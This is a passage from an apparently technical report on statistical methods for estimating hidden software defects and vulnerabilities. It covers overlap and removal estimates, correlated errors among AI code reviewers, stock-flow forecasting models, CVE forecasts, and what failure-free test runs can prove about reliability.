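Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain mathematically why such failures coincide. Let θ (theta) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on a given input. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

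**chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ**

Independence predicts only the first term. It is therefore correct only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to finders. If *p* is the chance that a randomly chosen finder catches a particular defect, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate will typically be too low by this factor:

**estimated total ÷ true total ≈ (average of p)² ÷ ((average of p)² + variance of p)**

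In the example with 50 easy defects (*p* = 0.8) and 50 hard ones (*p* = 0.1), the average *p* is 0.45 and its variance is 0.1225. The ratio is 0.2025 ÷ 0.325, or 62%, which is why two reviewers gave an estimate of 62 defects instead of 100. An estimate of half the true total, as in HoF-Bench, means the standard deviation of *p* is about as large as its average.

Some of that variation comes from the programming language. With four passes and the briefing, the median model found 81% of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. If language were the only source of this variation, two such models would give an estimate of about 82. Estimating each language separately would correct that part of the error, but the rest must come from other differences, such as how much code a model has to understand to notice the mistake.

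Testing can make the remaining defects more alike. Knight and Leveson suggest that a compiler or ordinary tests may catch a programmer's individual slips and leave the misconceptions that many programmers share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Something similar could happen if every company searches its code with the same few AI models, since the defects left will be the ones those models miss.

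### How alike are AI models?

When Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the expected 115. In the original experiment, where students wrote the programs, the number was about ten times what was expected.

Using a different company's agent made little difference to which inputs the programs failed on. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents. Many programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Running three programs and taking a majority vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so the agents differed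 enough for voting to help.

Language models also make similar mistakes outside programming:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
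- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among people is 0.1 to 0.3.

These results are only indirect evidence about missed defects, because a multiple-choice question can have one especially tempting wrong answer, whereas a reviewer can overlook a defect for many reasons. But if more accurate models do make more similar mistakes, overlap estimates won't necessarily improve as the models do.

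Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested review directly, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by that same model, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised the share to 56.7%. That wasn't significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews found, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. The evidence for the same-model reviews is also weaker, because Song had no raw output for them and excluded one run whose origin was doubtful.

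A model that reviews its own code might miss the same defects it missed while writing. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 116 programming problems. The reviewer could read and rewrite a draft but couldn't run it.

| Writer | Wrong drafts | Reviewer | Wrong drafts corrected | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 33 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
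| Codex GPT-5.5 | 33 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

Codex corrected almost two thirds of its own mistakes, so a model can later find defects it wrote itself. Codex was no better than Claude at correcting Claude's mistakes, and it broke 13 programs that had worked. Ten wrong drafts are too few to say whether the two models tend to miss the same defects, and a reviewer can notice a defect but fail to repair it. Still, a team that picks a reviewer only because it is a different model could end up with worse code.

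### When the second finder is stronger

The removal method assumes two equal searches, and Firefox shows what happens when they aren't equal. Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes and Claude Mythos Preview later led to 271, so the formula gives

**N = 22² ÷ (22 − 271) ≈ −2**

An estimate of minus two vulnerabilities in Firefox is obviously wrong. A smaller difference between finders is more dangerous because the wrong estimate can look reasonable. Suppose a program has 1,000 defects and a model finds 10% of them, or 100. If it then finds 10% of the remaining 900, or 90, the estimate is 100² ÷ (100 − 90) = 1,000, which is correct. If a slightly better model instead finds 11% of the 900, or 99, the estimate is 100² ÷ (100 − 99) = 10,000.

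The formula can allow for a stronger second finder. If that finder is *r* times as likely to catch each defect, then

**N = r × n₁² ÷ (r × n₁ − n₂)**

The Firefox estimate depends heavily on r, the relative strength of the two models. It is about 420 vulnerabilities if r is 13, about 1,500 if r is 12.5, and about 149,000 if r is 12.32. If r is 13.4, the estimate is about 270, which is fewer than the 293 already fixed. Nobody could measure r precisely enough to choose between these estimates, even if the code and the rest of Mozilla's system had stayed the same.

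In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, Aggarwal and Singh use the removal method to illustrate how many vulnerabilities AI might reveal. In their hypothetical example, an AI system finds 800 vulnerabilities, then 720 more in a second search of equal effort, which implies 8,000 in total. They conclude that vulnerabilities were probably always plentiful. That may be true, but the figures are invented, so they aren't evidence for it. Real counts could also fall this slowly from one search to the next for another reason.

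AI models sometimes stop after finding a few problems. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested older models on files with up to nine vulnerabilities. Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the vulnerabilities in C files with one, but only 46% in C files with nine. In *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues call this *count bias* and built a benchmark of 20,000 files to measure it.

Count bias can push overlap and removal estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a file has nine defects and a model always stops after reporting the four most obvious. Two searches of the unchanged file find the same four, so the overlap estimate is four defects in total. If someone repairs those four before the second search, the model finds four more, and the removal estimate is infinite. A limit on the number of reports per search has the same effect.

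### Designs that would give better estimates

Finders that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same defects. A company could search the same version of its code with an AI model, a fuzzer, a static-analysis tool and human reviewers. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a static-analysis tool, compares AI reviewers' findings with that tool's. Claude Opus 4.6 reported all of the tool's SQL injection findings, but none of those about cross-site request forgery and only 8% of those about missing resource limits.

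Such different finders can also make the estimate too high, as the two specialist reviewers did. When the finders are of two kinds, the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes a covariance, which is negative if each finder tends to catch what the other misses. Estimating each type of vulnerability separately would help, as would checking the overlap with a third finder.

A slow but thorough finder is practical if it only has to inspect a random sample of files. Suppose AI models have found 200 confirmed defects in 2,000 files. Experts then closely inspect 100 files chosen at random, without seeing the AI results, and find 20 defects, including 8 that the models had found. The models seem to catch about 40% of defects, which implies a total of about 500. With only 20 defects in the sample, the 95% range is roughly 330 to 910, and it would be wider if defects cluster in a few files.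 The estimate will still be too low if the experts also tend to miss what the models miss.

Researchers can also randomise which model searches each file first. If an old model searches a random half of the files first and a new model searches the other half first, comparing the results of these first searches shows how much stronger the new model is. Otherwise, one model might seem better only because it had easier files or searched before anyone had removed the obvious defects.

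Planted defects may be too easy to find for AI models as well as for people. Aggarwal and Singh describe a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI systems searched open-source projects for planted vulnerabilities. The detection rate rose from 37% in 2024 to 86% in 2025, when the winning systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities. The 86% rate probably doesn't apply to the real vulnerabilities, because they had survived years of testing and the planted ones had not. If it did apply, only about three real vulnerabilities would be left, which is hard to believe.

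A better test would use real defects that stayed hidden for years, put back into the code. It should include some that people or fuzzers found, so that it isn't limited to what AI can find. The defects should also be too recent or too obscure for the models to have read about them in training. Simecek and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had read about their 95 defects.

Anyone who publishes an overlap estimate should first remove false alarms and duplicate reports and check that the finders aren't specialists, then present the estimate as a lower bound. For the four leading models in HoF-Bench, the result would be "68 found, at least 70 in total". Also reporting the share of realistic planted defects that the models missed would show readers how far above 70 the true number might be.

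## Can the methods be combined into one forecast?

Each method measures a different part of the same process, so one short equation can combine them. Such a model can forecast fairly well how many defects will surface in the next year if people keep searching at the same rate, but it is much worse at estimating how many are still hidden. In the hypothetical case below, plausible inputs give anywhere from about 220 to 6,000 hidden defects. Several researchers have built models that combine some of the methods, but none used data from AI-written code.

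### The stock equation

Let U be the hidden stock. Each month, *h* new defects enter released code. A given hidden defect has a chance *s* of surfacing that month through ordinary use, and a chance *d* of surfacing because a finder catches it. The stock then changes at the rate

**dU/dt = h − (s + d) × U**

This is the Goel-Okumoto model with a steady inflow of new defects. If the three rates stay constant, the stock settles at the level where as many defects surface as enter:

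**U = h ÷ (s + d)**

The table shows where the evidence for each term comes from.

| Term | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| h, new defects per month | Defect rates of newly written code, multiplied by the amount of code | Detectors disagree about the same code |
| s, surfacing through use | Failure records and measured lifetimes of past vulnerabilities | They describe older, human-written code |
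| d, surfacing through finders | Yields of AI searches, and what happened when firms got a better model | Few companies publish how hard they searched |
| U, the stock itself | Overlap between finders | Usually too low |

Historical lifetimes can't fully separate *s* from *d*, because people have always found vulnerabilities both by searching and by accident. A practical solution is to let *s* cover all discovery before AI finders arrived, and *d* only what they add. Using a single value of *s* for a whole project has some empirical support. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that lifetimes were roughly exponential, as a constant *s* implies, and that they did not differ significantly between types of vulnerability in the same project.

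The value of *d* is much less stable. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) argues that AI-written code may have weak "forward security", meaning that code that survives today's models may not survive next year's. It also notes that attackers may have private models better than any that defenders can use. A forecaster should therefore treat *d* as changing in steps, one for each new generation of finders.

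### A worked case

Suppose a large company adds 100 defects a month and they stay hidden for 48 months on average, so s = 1/48. Without AI finders, the stock of hidden defects settles at 100 × 48 = 4,800. If the company then starts using AI finders that catch 10% of the hidden defects each month (d = 0.1), the stock falls towards 100 ÷ (1/48 + 0.1), or about 830.

If AI also triples the rate at which defects enter, the stock settles at about 2,480 instead. The next table compares the two cases.

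| Months after the finders start | Hidden, h = 100 | Surfacing per month, h = 100 | Hidden, h = 300 | Surfacing per month, h = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 | 580 | 4,800 | 580 |
| 6 | 2,750 | 332 | 3,610 | 436 |
| 12 | 1,760 | 213 | 3,030 | 366 |
| 24 | 1,050 | 126 | 2,610 | 315 |
| Long run | 830 | 100 | 2,480 | 300 |

The finders immediately raise the monthly count from 100 to 580, although the software is no worse than it was the month before. Even if the company adds defects three times as fast, it ends up with about half as many hidden defects as it started with. It would have to add 580 a month for the number of hidden defects to return to 4,800.

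That conclusion holds only if the finders can catch every kind of defect. In the test by Simecek and colleagues, all ten models missed the same 11 of the 95 vulnerabilities, nine of them in C code. If AI finders never catch 12 of every 100 new defects, those 12 build up to 12 × 48 = 576 hidden defects. Hidden defects from the other 88 level off at about 730, so the total is about 1,300 instead of 830, and the finders can't catch 44% of it. The missed share may be lower for the best finders, because a stronger AI system had originally found all 95. But that also means the test included only defects that some AI could find, so the share among all defects may be higher.

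Growth has a larger effect than a one-off increase. If the inflow has been doubling every six months for a long time, half of all the defects ever introduced are less than six months old, and few of those have had time to surface. The share still hidden is

**g ÷ (g + s + d)**

where *g* is the monthly growth rate, here ln 2 ÷ 6 = 0.116. With s = 1/48 and no AI finders, about 85% of all defects ever introduced are hidden at any time. With d = 0.1 the share is still 49%.

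In this case, the number of surfaced defects also doubles every six months, whatever the values of *s* and *d*. The growth of this count therefore shows how fast the inflow is growing, but not whether there are five hidden defects or just one for each surfaced defect.

### Why the count needs an overlap estimate

Now take a new project that starts with no defects and has no AI finders. For the first few months, the stock is roughly *ht*, because hardly anything has surfaced yet. Defects surface at *s* times that rate, and adding them up to time *T* gives

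**defects surfaced ≈ h × s × T² ÷ 2**

Only the product of *h* and *s* matters, so doubling the inflow and halving the chance of surfacing gives nearly the same count, as the next table shows.

| New defects per month | Average hidden time | Surfaced after 6 months | Surfaced after 12 months | Hidden after 12 months | Hidden in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 months | 35 | 128 | 472 | 1,200 |
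| 100 | 48 months | 36 | 138 | 1,062 | 4,800 |
| 200 | 96 months | 37 | 144 | 2,256 | 19,200 |
| 400 | 192 months | 37 | 147 | 4,653 | 76,800 |

A count of 138 typically varies by about 12 in either direction by chance, so a year of data isn't enough to distinguish the last three rows, even though their long-run stocks differ sixteenfold.

The count becomes more informative if the project runs long enough. Once the number of hidden defects levels off, as many surface each month as enter, so the monthly count equals *h*. But levelling off takes several times the average time a defect stays hidden, and *h* would have to stay constant for all those years.

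An overlap estimate can separate the two rates without waiting for failures, because it measures the stock of hidden defects at one moment. Suppose several finders search a frozen copy of the project in the second row after 12 months, and the overlap in their findings gives a correct estimate of 1,062 hidden defects. About 22 defects surfaced in the last month, so s = 22 ÷ 1,062, or about 1/48. Adding the 138 defects that have already surfaced gives 1,200 defects in 12 months, so h = 100.

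The overlap estimate can easily be half the true number when two searches by one AI model miss the same defects. In that case, the same steps give s = 1/24 and h = 56. These wrong values still fit the first year, and they predict that about 350 defects will surface in the second. The correct values predict 373, with chance variation of about 19. But the wrong values give a stock of about 850 at the end of the second year, when it is really 1,890.

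The overlap estimate and the count must also cover the same defects. If the finders report only security flaws and the count includes every bug fix, dividing one by the other gives a meaningless *s*.

### How uncertain the result is

Each input needs a range as well as a single value. The ranges here come mostly from vulnerabilities, because researchers have measured those best.

The inflow depends on the defect rate of new code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found 10.04 scanner warnings per 1,000 lines of AI-written code, compared with 13.56 for similar human code. Both had roughly 0.5 high-risk warnings per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a company that adds 200,000 lines of AI-written code a month would get about 100 high-risk warnings a month, so it might use an *h* of 100.

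The choice of detector can change that number tenfold, and the choice of AI model affects it less. In the study by Blain and Noiseux, the share of vulnerable outputs ranged from 48% for the best of seven models to 62% for the worst. A range of 33 to 300 defects a month is reasonable if the company has no better information about its own code.

For *s*, average lifetimes of two to eight years cover nearly all the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied.

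No one has measured *d* directly, but two events give a rough idea of it. Mosk's lower estimate is that early access to Claude Mythos Preview raised firms' disclosures by 40%. If the firms' stocks had not changed much and *s* was 1/48, then *d* was 0.4/48, or about 0.008 a month. The true figure could be higher, because firms had not yet published most of what they found. The figure for Firefox is much higher. Mozilla went from about 25 security fixes a month to 423, a 17-fold rise, which implies a *d* of about 0.3 for that month. Mozilla probably can't sustain that rate, because some of it came from an unusually intense search.

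The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. When all inputs are at their middle values, the long-run stock is about 1,410.

| Input | Middle value | Range | Hidden stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 100 a month | 33 to 300 | 470 to 4,240 |
| s | 1/48 a month | 1/96 to 1/24 | 1,660 to 1,090 |
| d | 0.05 a month | 0.008 to 0.3 | 3,470 to 310 |

The power of the finders matters most, closely followed by the inflow. The time that defects would stay hidden without AI finders matters little here, because AI finders (*d*) uncover most of them. It matters much more for code that nobody searches with AI, where *d* is zero and the same range of *s* gives a stock of between 2,400 and 9,600.

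If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and log-normal, the combined 90% range is about 220 to 6,000. Halving the width of the range for *s* would hardly change the combined range. A company that wants a better estimate should focus on measuring its finders and thoroughly checking a random sample of its new code.

### Errors that go together

The errors are probably not independent, which can make the range much wider or narrower. The stock is about 10,400 if *h* is at the top of its range and *d* is at the bottom, and about 100 in the opposite case. It is about 940 if both are at the top and about 1,140 if both are at the bottom.

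Fitting the model to a count of surfaced defects produces the wide version. The count determines only the product of the inflow and the rate of surfacing, so underestimating one means overestimating the other. These errors cancel in a forecast of how many defects will surface, but they compound in an estimate of the stock of hidden defects, which divides one by the other.

Shared blind spots are harder to notice. Suppose a company uses similar AI models to measure the defect rate of new code and to produce the overlap estimate. If the models all miss the same kind of defect, both numbers will be too low, and their agreement will seem to confirm them. To discover the mistake, the company would need different evidence, such as failures in use or close inspection by experts.

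The true values of the inputs can also change together. A better model may write code with fewer defects per line, find more existing defects and lead people to produce far more code. A forecaster who varies the inputs separately will miss this, so it is better to write out a few scenarios for the next generation of models, each with its own *h* and *d*.

### Models that already combine the pieces

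The oldest idea for combining failure times with capture-recapture is to keep tracking a defect after repairing it. When a defect first causes a failure, programmers fix it but leave a counter at that place in the code to record each later time the defect would have caused another failure.

A program with 40 failures in 50 hours could have started with about 100 defects or about 820, and a growth model can hardly distinguish the two cases. By the end of the 50 hours, the 40 counters should have recorded about 11 repeats if the program started with about 100 defects, and about one if it started with about 820. The number of repeats therefore separates the two cases far better than the timing of the first failures does.

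Hayakawa and Yip (2000), in *A Gibbs-Sampler Approach to Estimate the Number of Faults in a System*, built a Bayesian version of this method and applied it to 43 first failures of an information system that registered aircraft movements. The system had no counters to record repeat failures, so they simulated the repeats, assuming that every defect causes failures equally often. Including the repeats narrowed the range of the estimated total, made it depend less on their prior assumptions, and tended to raise it. But this was an easy test, because their model also assumes that every defect causes failures equally often.

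*Software Reliability Modeling Based on Capture-Recapture Sampling* (Okamura and Dohi, 2009) comes closest to a full combination. Its *dynamic capture-recapture* model uses Bayesian estimation to fit one set of values to both the overlap data and the way detection changes over time. In simulated testing projects, the model was more accurate than ordinary capture-recapture or a growth model alone, but real finders may violate assumptions that held in the simulations.

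Both methods need repeat discoveries, and a released program can supply these too. Bucholz and Laplante (2009), in *A dynamic capture-recapture model for software defect prediction*, replaced expert inspectors with users' defect reports, which makes the approach suitable for open-source software. Duplicate reports, which maintainers usually close and forget, are some of the most useful data they have for estimating how many defects remain hidden, provided that the second reporter didn't copy the first.

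Other Bayesian models estimate the total number of bugs and the software's reliability together from ordinary test results. *Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling* (Dey and Chakraborty, 2022) allows for bugs of different "sizes" and applies its model to two real sets of testing data. *Size biased Multinomial Modelling of detection data in Software testing* (2024) applies a related model to software from India's space agency, ISRO, in which testers had found 61 bugs. Allowing for size addresses one of the main reasons for low estimates, but these models describe a testing phase and don't account for new code being added.

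Stringfellow and colleagues used both capture-recapture and curve-fitting for a real release decision, and compared them with a simple method based on experience. Capture-recapture and curve-fitting have a practical advantage for AI-written code because, unlike the experience-based method, they work for new systems with no history and for releases that differ greatly from earlier ones.

### Models with an inflow of new defects

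Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, uses an equation almost identical to the one above. In Faghani's notation, the pool of hidden vulnerabilities changes at the rate

**dU/dt = η − d − χ**

where η (eta) is the number introduced, *d* is the number discovered and χ (chi) is the number removed without anyone finding them. Discovery is proportional to U. It also depends on how much of the system is open to attack, how well people search it and a factor *k* for the speed-up from AI.

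The extra term for unnoticed removal matters if AI makes it easy to rewrite old code. Suppose that, in the worked case without AI finders, rewriting removes 2% of the hidden defects each month. The stock then settles at about 2,450 defects instead of 4,800, and only 51 surface each month although 100 enter. Someone who used the number that surface as an estimate of the number that enter would be too low by about half.

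Faghani simulated 260 connected computer systems over 70 time steps, with AI speeding up discovery by as much as ten times, mainly to study the queue of repairs that follows. All the inputs were invented, but Faghani suggests how an organisation could replace them with real ones. It could estimate *k* by comparing the findings of AI-assisted and ordinary tests, and η from its release frequency and the number of defects that appeared after past releases. However, that number would leave out defects that have not surfaced.

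*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds attackers, whose number grows while a vulnerability stays open. In this theoretical model, a few vulnerabilities that stay open unusually long can attract so many attacks that the average number of attacks per vulnerability has no finite limit. Two companies with the same number of hidden defects could therefore face very different risks, depending on how long their slowest repairs take.

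In a 2019 USENIX column, Dan Geer instead estimated public attacks by multiplying five factors. The table shows how weak the evidence he gave for each factor was.

| Factor | Geer's value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New lines of code a year | 100 billion | An unsupported claim of 111 billion, and about 20 million programmers writing 10,000 to 15,000 lines each |
| Defects per 1,000 lines | 40 | A rule of thumb of 25 to 50 |
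| Share that are vulnerabilities | 1% | Figures from Veracode that imply 0.25% |
| Share that attackers turn into a working attack | 0.5% | 5.8% of very severe vulnerabilities in one database had an exploit or a demonstration of one |
| Share that become public | 50% | None |

Geer thought the result of 100,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, but the evidence allows an even wider range. Twenty million programmers at that pace would write 200 to 300 billion lines, which is two to three times the claimed total (the column mistakenly gives this ratio as 20–30%). Multiplying all the lowest values gives about 16,000 attacks a year, and multiplying all the highest gives over four million. The top figure is certainly too high, because most vulnerabilities are less attractive to attackers than the very severe ones.

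The first three factors are one way to estimate *h*. But the chain has no delay, so it treats every defect as if its whole effect came in the year it was written. This makes little difference when output is steady, but when output doubles every six months, most of the defects' effect is still to come.

### A fair test

A combined model has more inputs than a simple one, so it can fit past data more closely without predicting any better. Engineers can check it as they would a growth model, with a *back-test* that uses only data from before a past date to forecast what happened after that date.

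In *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Nguyen and Massacci (2013) fitted eight models to data from the first months of 30 releases of four web browsers, then tested the models' predictions for the next 3, 6 and 12 months. A straight line predicted best for releases less than a year old, while S-shaped curves were better for releases one to three years old. Two of the eight models fitted so badly that Nguyen and Massacci rejected them outright.

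It makes sense that a straight line does well. If vulnerabilities stay hidden for 48 months on average and nobody adds code, the number discovered each month falls by only 22% in a year, so the running total grows almost in a straight line. Any combined model has to beat that line. Nguyen and Massacci's scores probably overstate the accuracy of all the models, though, because they include the months used to fit each curve.

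A forecast can also be close one year and too low the next. FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecasts the year's number of CVEs every February. Its 2025 forecast was off by 7.48%. For 2026 it gave a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*. In June, FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 because CVEs were running 46.3% above expectations.

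That percentage depends on which forecast it refers to. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) compares the 20,293 CVEs published by the end of April with a February forecast of 43,757 for the year. But FIRST's median forecast in February was 59,427, according to *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026). Spread evenly over the year, that is about 19,500 by the end of April, so the actual count was only about 4% higher.

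The revised forecast also failed. Gamblin's model extended the recent trend and predicted 5,499 CVEs for August, but Greig (2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 10,740 disclosures that month. Google's counts run higher than Gamblin's, but the difference in January was only about 18%. The company DefectDojo wrote that the year's total passed 66,000 in September. If disclosures continued at about 10,000 a month, the year would end near 100,000, still inside FIRST's original range.

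A trend line can't predict a jump in finders' ability to detect vulnerabilities, and a combined model could do better. But the CVE count also rose for administrative reasons. Gamblin attributes almost all of the excess up to April to two organisations that began assigning many more CVE numbers, often to vulnerabilities that were already known. A back-test that counts CVEs would include these extra numbers as new discoveries.

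For AI-written code, a fair back-test could work like this:

1. Choose a set of projects with agent-attributed code and freeze their code and records at a date at least a year ago.
2. Estimate the inputs using only information from before that date. Any AI finders used for the overlap estimate should have been trained on data from before it as well, or they may remember defects that people reported later.
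3. Forecast how many defects in the frozen code will surface in the next 6 and 12 months, with a 50% and a 90% range. Forecast defects in newer code separately.
4. Make the same forecasts with a straight line, with a growth curve and with the assumption that the last six months will repeat themselves.
5. Count only new defects, using one definition and the date of the first report or fix.
6. Repeat the test with other projects and other dates, and use the prequential likelihood ratio to compare how much probability each method gave to the actual counts. This penalises a method that gives narrow ranges and misses.

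The forecaster should also score the combined model twice, once with the search effort expected at the freezing date and once with the effort that people actually made. If only the second forecast is good, the error came from predicting the search effort, not from the model's estimates of the defects. If both are bad, the model is wrong about the number of hidden defects or the chance that each one surfaces.

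There may be too few confirmed vulnerabilities for this. The Georgia Tech tracker listed only 78 by late March 2026, spread over many projects. Ordinary bug fixes are more common. The 2,457 defects in *PROBE* already have a fixed starting date, but the projects they come from contain much more than AI-written code.

Even the model that forecasts best can be wrong about the number of hidden defects. In the example with the halved overlap estimate, the right and wrong values predicted 373 and 350 defects for the second year, which are too close to tell apart reliably using a single project. A new, better finder allows a stronger test. A finder that catches 10% of hidden defects a month should find about 106 in the first month if 1,062 are hidden, but only about 53 if half as many are. Developers have to measure the new finder's detection rate on old code whose defects they already know before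 they run it on the current version.

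## What does a long run without failures prove?

A run without failures puts an upper limit on a program's failure rate, equal to about three divided by the length of the run. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the program probably fails less than once in 1,000 hours, which is good enough for most software. If a system must fail no more than once in a billion hours, showing this by testing would take about 340,000 years. Without any testing, machine-checked proofs can rule out some kinds of failure, but not all, and AI has recently made these proofs much easier to produce.

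### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of the inputs that users give it, and testers draw their inputs at random from the same mix. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

To find the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

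**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If the program's failure rate were above 3/n, it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper limit on its failure rate.

The coding agents' missile-interceptor programs that passed 200 random tests had an upper limit of 3/200, or 1.5%, on their failure rate. They actually failed on about 0.04% of inputs on average, so the limit was correct, but it was far from showing that the programs had no defects.

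The rule also works for running time. If a program fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the upper limit on λ after such a run is 3/*t*.

| Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine | Time on 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
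| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

The last column applies only if the machines get different inputs, because ten thousand machines given the same inputs provide little more evidence than one.

The limit also depends on noticing failures, so it doubles if an automatic checker catches only half of them. Littlewood and Strigini (*Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, 2011) point out that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt is now often whether the test equipment and the checker are right. Like other failure rates, the limit doesn't account for attackers.

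### An even chance of lasting as long again

The billion-hour target comes from aviation, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the requirement formally excludes software faults. The target still allows about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so it isn't absurdly strict.

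They calculated what an observer should expect after t₀ hours without a failure, if the observer initially considered every failure rate equally plausible. The chance of running for another *t* hours without a failure is

**t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)**

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It has only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. This is consistent with the 3/t₀ limit. A program with a failure rate right at the limit would have a 5% chance of lasting as long again, while one with a far lower rate would almost certainly do so, and the average over all plausible rates is 50%.

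Engineers know something about a program before they test it, so Littlewood and Strigini also tried more realistic prior beliefs. Suppose an engineer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the engineer had to believe before the test that the chance was 45.8%, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

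Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA without using prior beliefs. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure at that rate would take an average of 1.1 million years running one copy of the program, or 114 years running 10,000 copies.

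Butler and Finelli also looked for shortcuts and found that reliability growth models don't provide one. They fitted a model to the first six bugs removed from an experimental program. It implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Running three versions of a program and taking a majority vote seems more promising, but the benefit depends on whether the versions fail independently. If each version runs once a second and fails once in a million executions, the chance of a wrong majority in any hour is about one in 100 million with independence, but could be as high as one in 100 without it. To know which figure is closer, engineers would have to measure how often two versions fail together, and those joint failures must be as rare as the system failures the target allows.

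### What earlier evidence can add

Prior knowledge clearly matters, but few engineers could say how plausible they find every possible failure rate. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less, perhaps only an engineer's confidence *c* that the program has no defect that could cause a failure. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that confidence.

If the program does have defects and they make it fail at rate λ, its chance of lasting another *t* hours after t₀ good ones is

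**(c + (1 − c) × e^(−λ(t₀ + t))) ÷ (c + (1 − c) × e^(−λt₀))**

The worst case is the λ that makes this chance smallest. This λ has a moderate value, as it does in the N/(eT) bound on the failure rate. The table compares the results with Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no useful prior knowledge.

| Prior belief | Chance of lasting as long again | Chance of lasting ten times as long again |
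|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally plausible | 50% | 9% |
| 50% confidence in no defects | At least 83% | At least 60% |
| 90% confidence in no defects | At least 97% | At least 93% |

Some confidence that the program is perfect therefore helps a great deal. But over much longer periods, the guaranteed chance falls towards *c*, because a defect might be so rare that the test was very unlikely to trigger it. Someone who needs a one-in-a-billion guarantee has to be almost that sure before testing starts.

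Careful design, reviews and proofs can raise *c*. Littlewood and Strigini argue that these practices are evidence for a "probability of perfection", not for any particular failure rate. But they are hard to convert into a number because engineers have rarely recorded how well they work. For example, nobody systematically collects cases in which a "proved" property turned out to be false.

### When the code changes every week

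A failure-free record applies only to the version of the program that was run and the way it was used. A small repair can introduce a defect that makes the program much less reliable, and according to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time. New users can have a similar effect by supplying a different mix of inputs, as Derek Jones did with the interceptor programs.

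Suppose a company rewrites a program every week and runs it on one server. Each version runs for 168 hours, so a week without failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/168, or one failure in 56 hours. After a year without failures, the company could add up the hours from the current version and the 51 it replaced, and claim a limit of one failure in about 2,900 hours. That limit would be right only if all 52 versions had the same failure rate.

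The year is better evidence about how well the company produces new versions. If each version counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% on the share of versions that fail in their first week. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this situation too. After *n* successes in *n* trials, and with no prior knowledge, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

**(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)**

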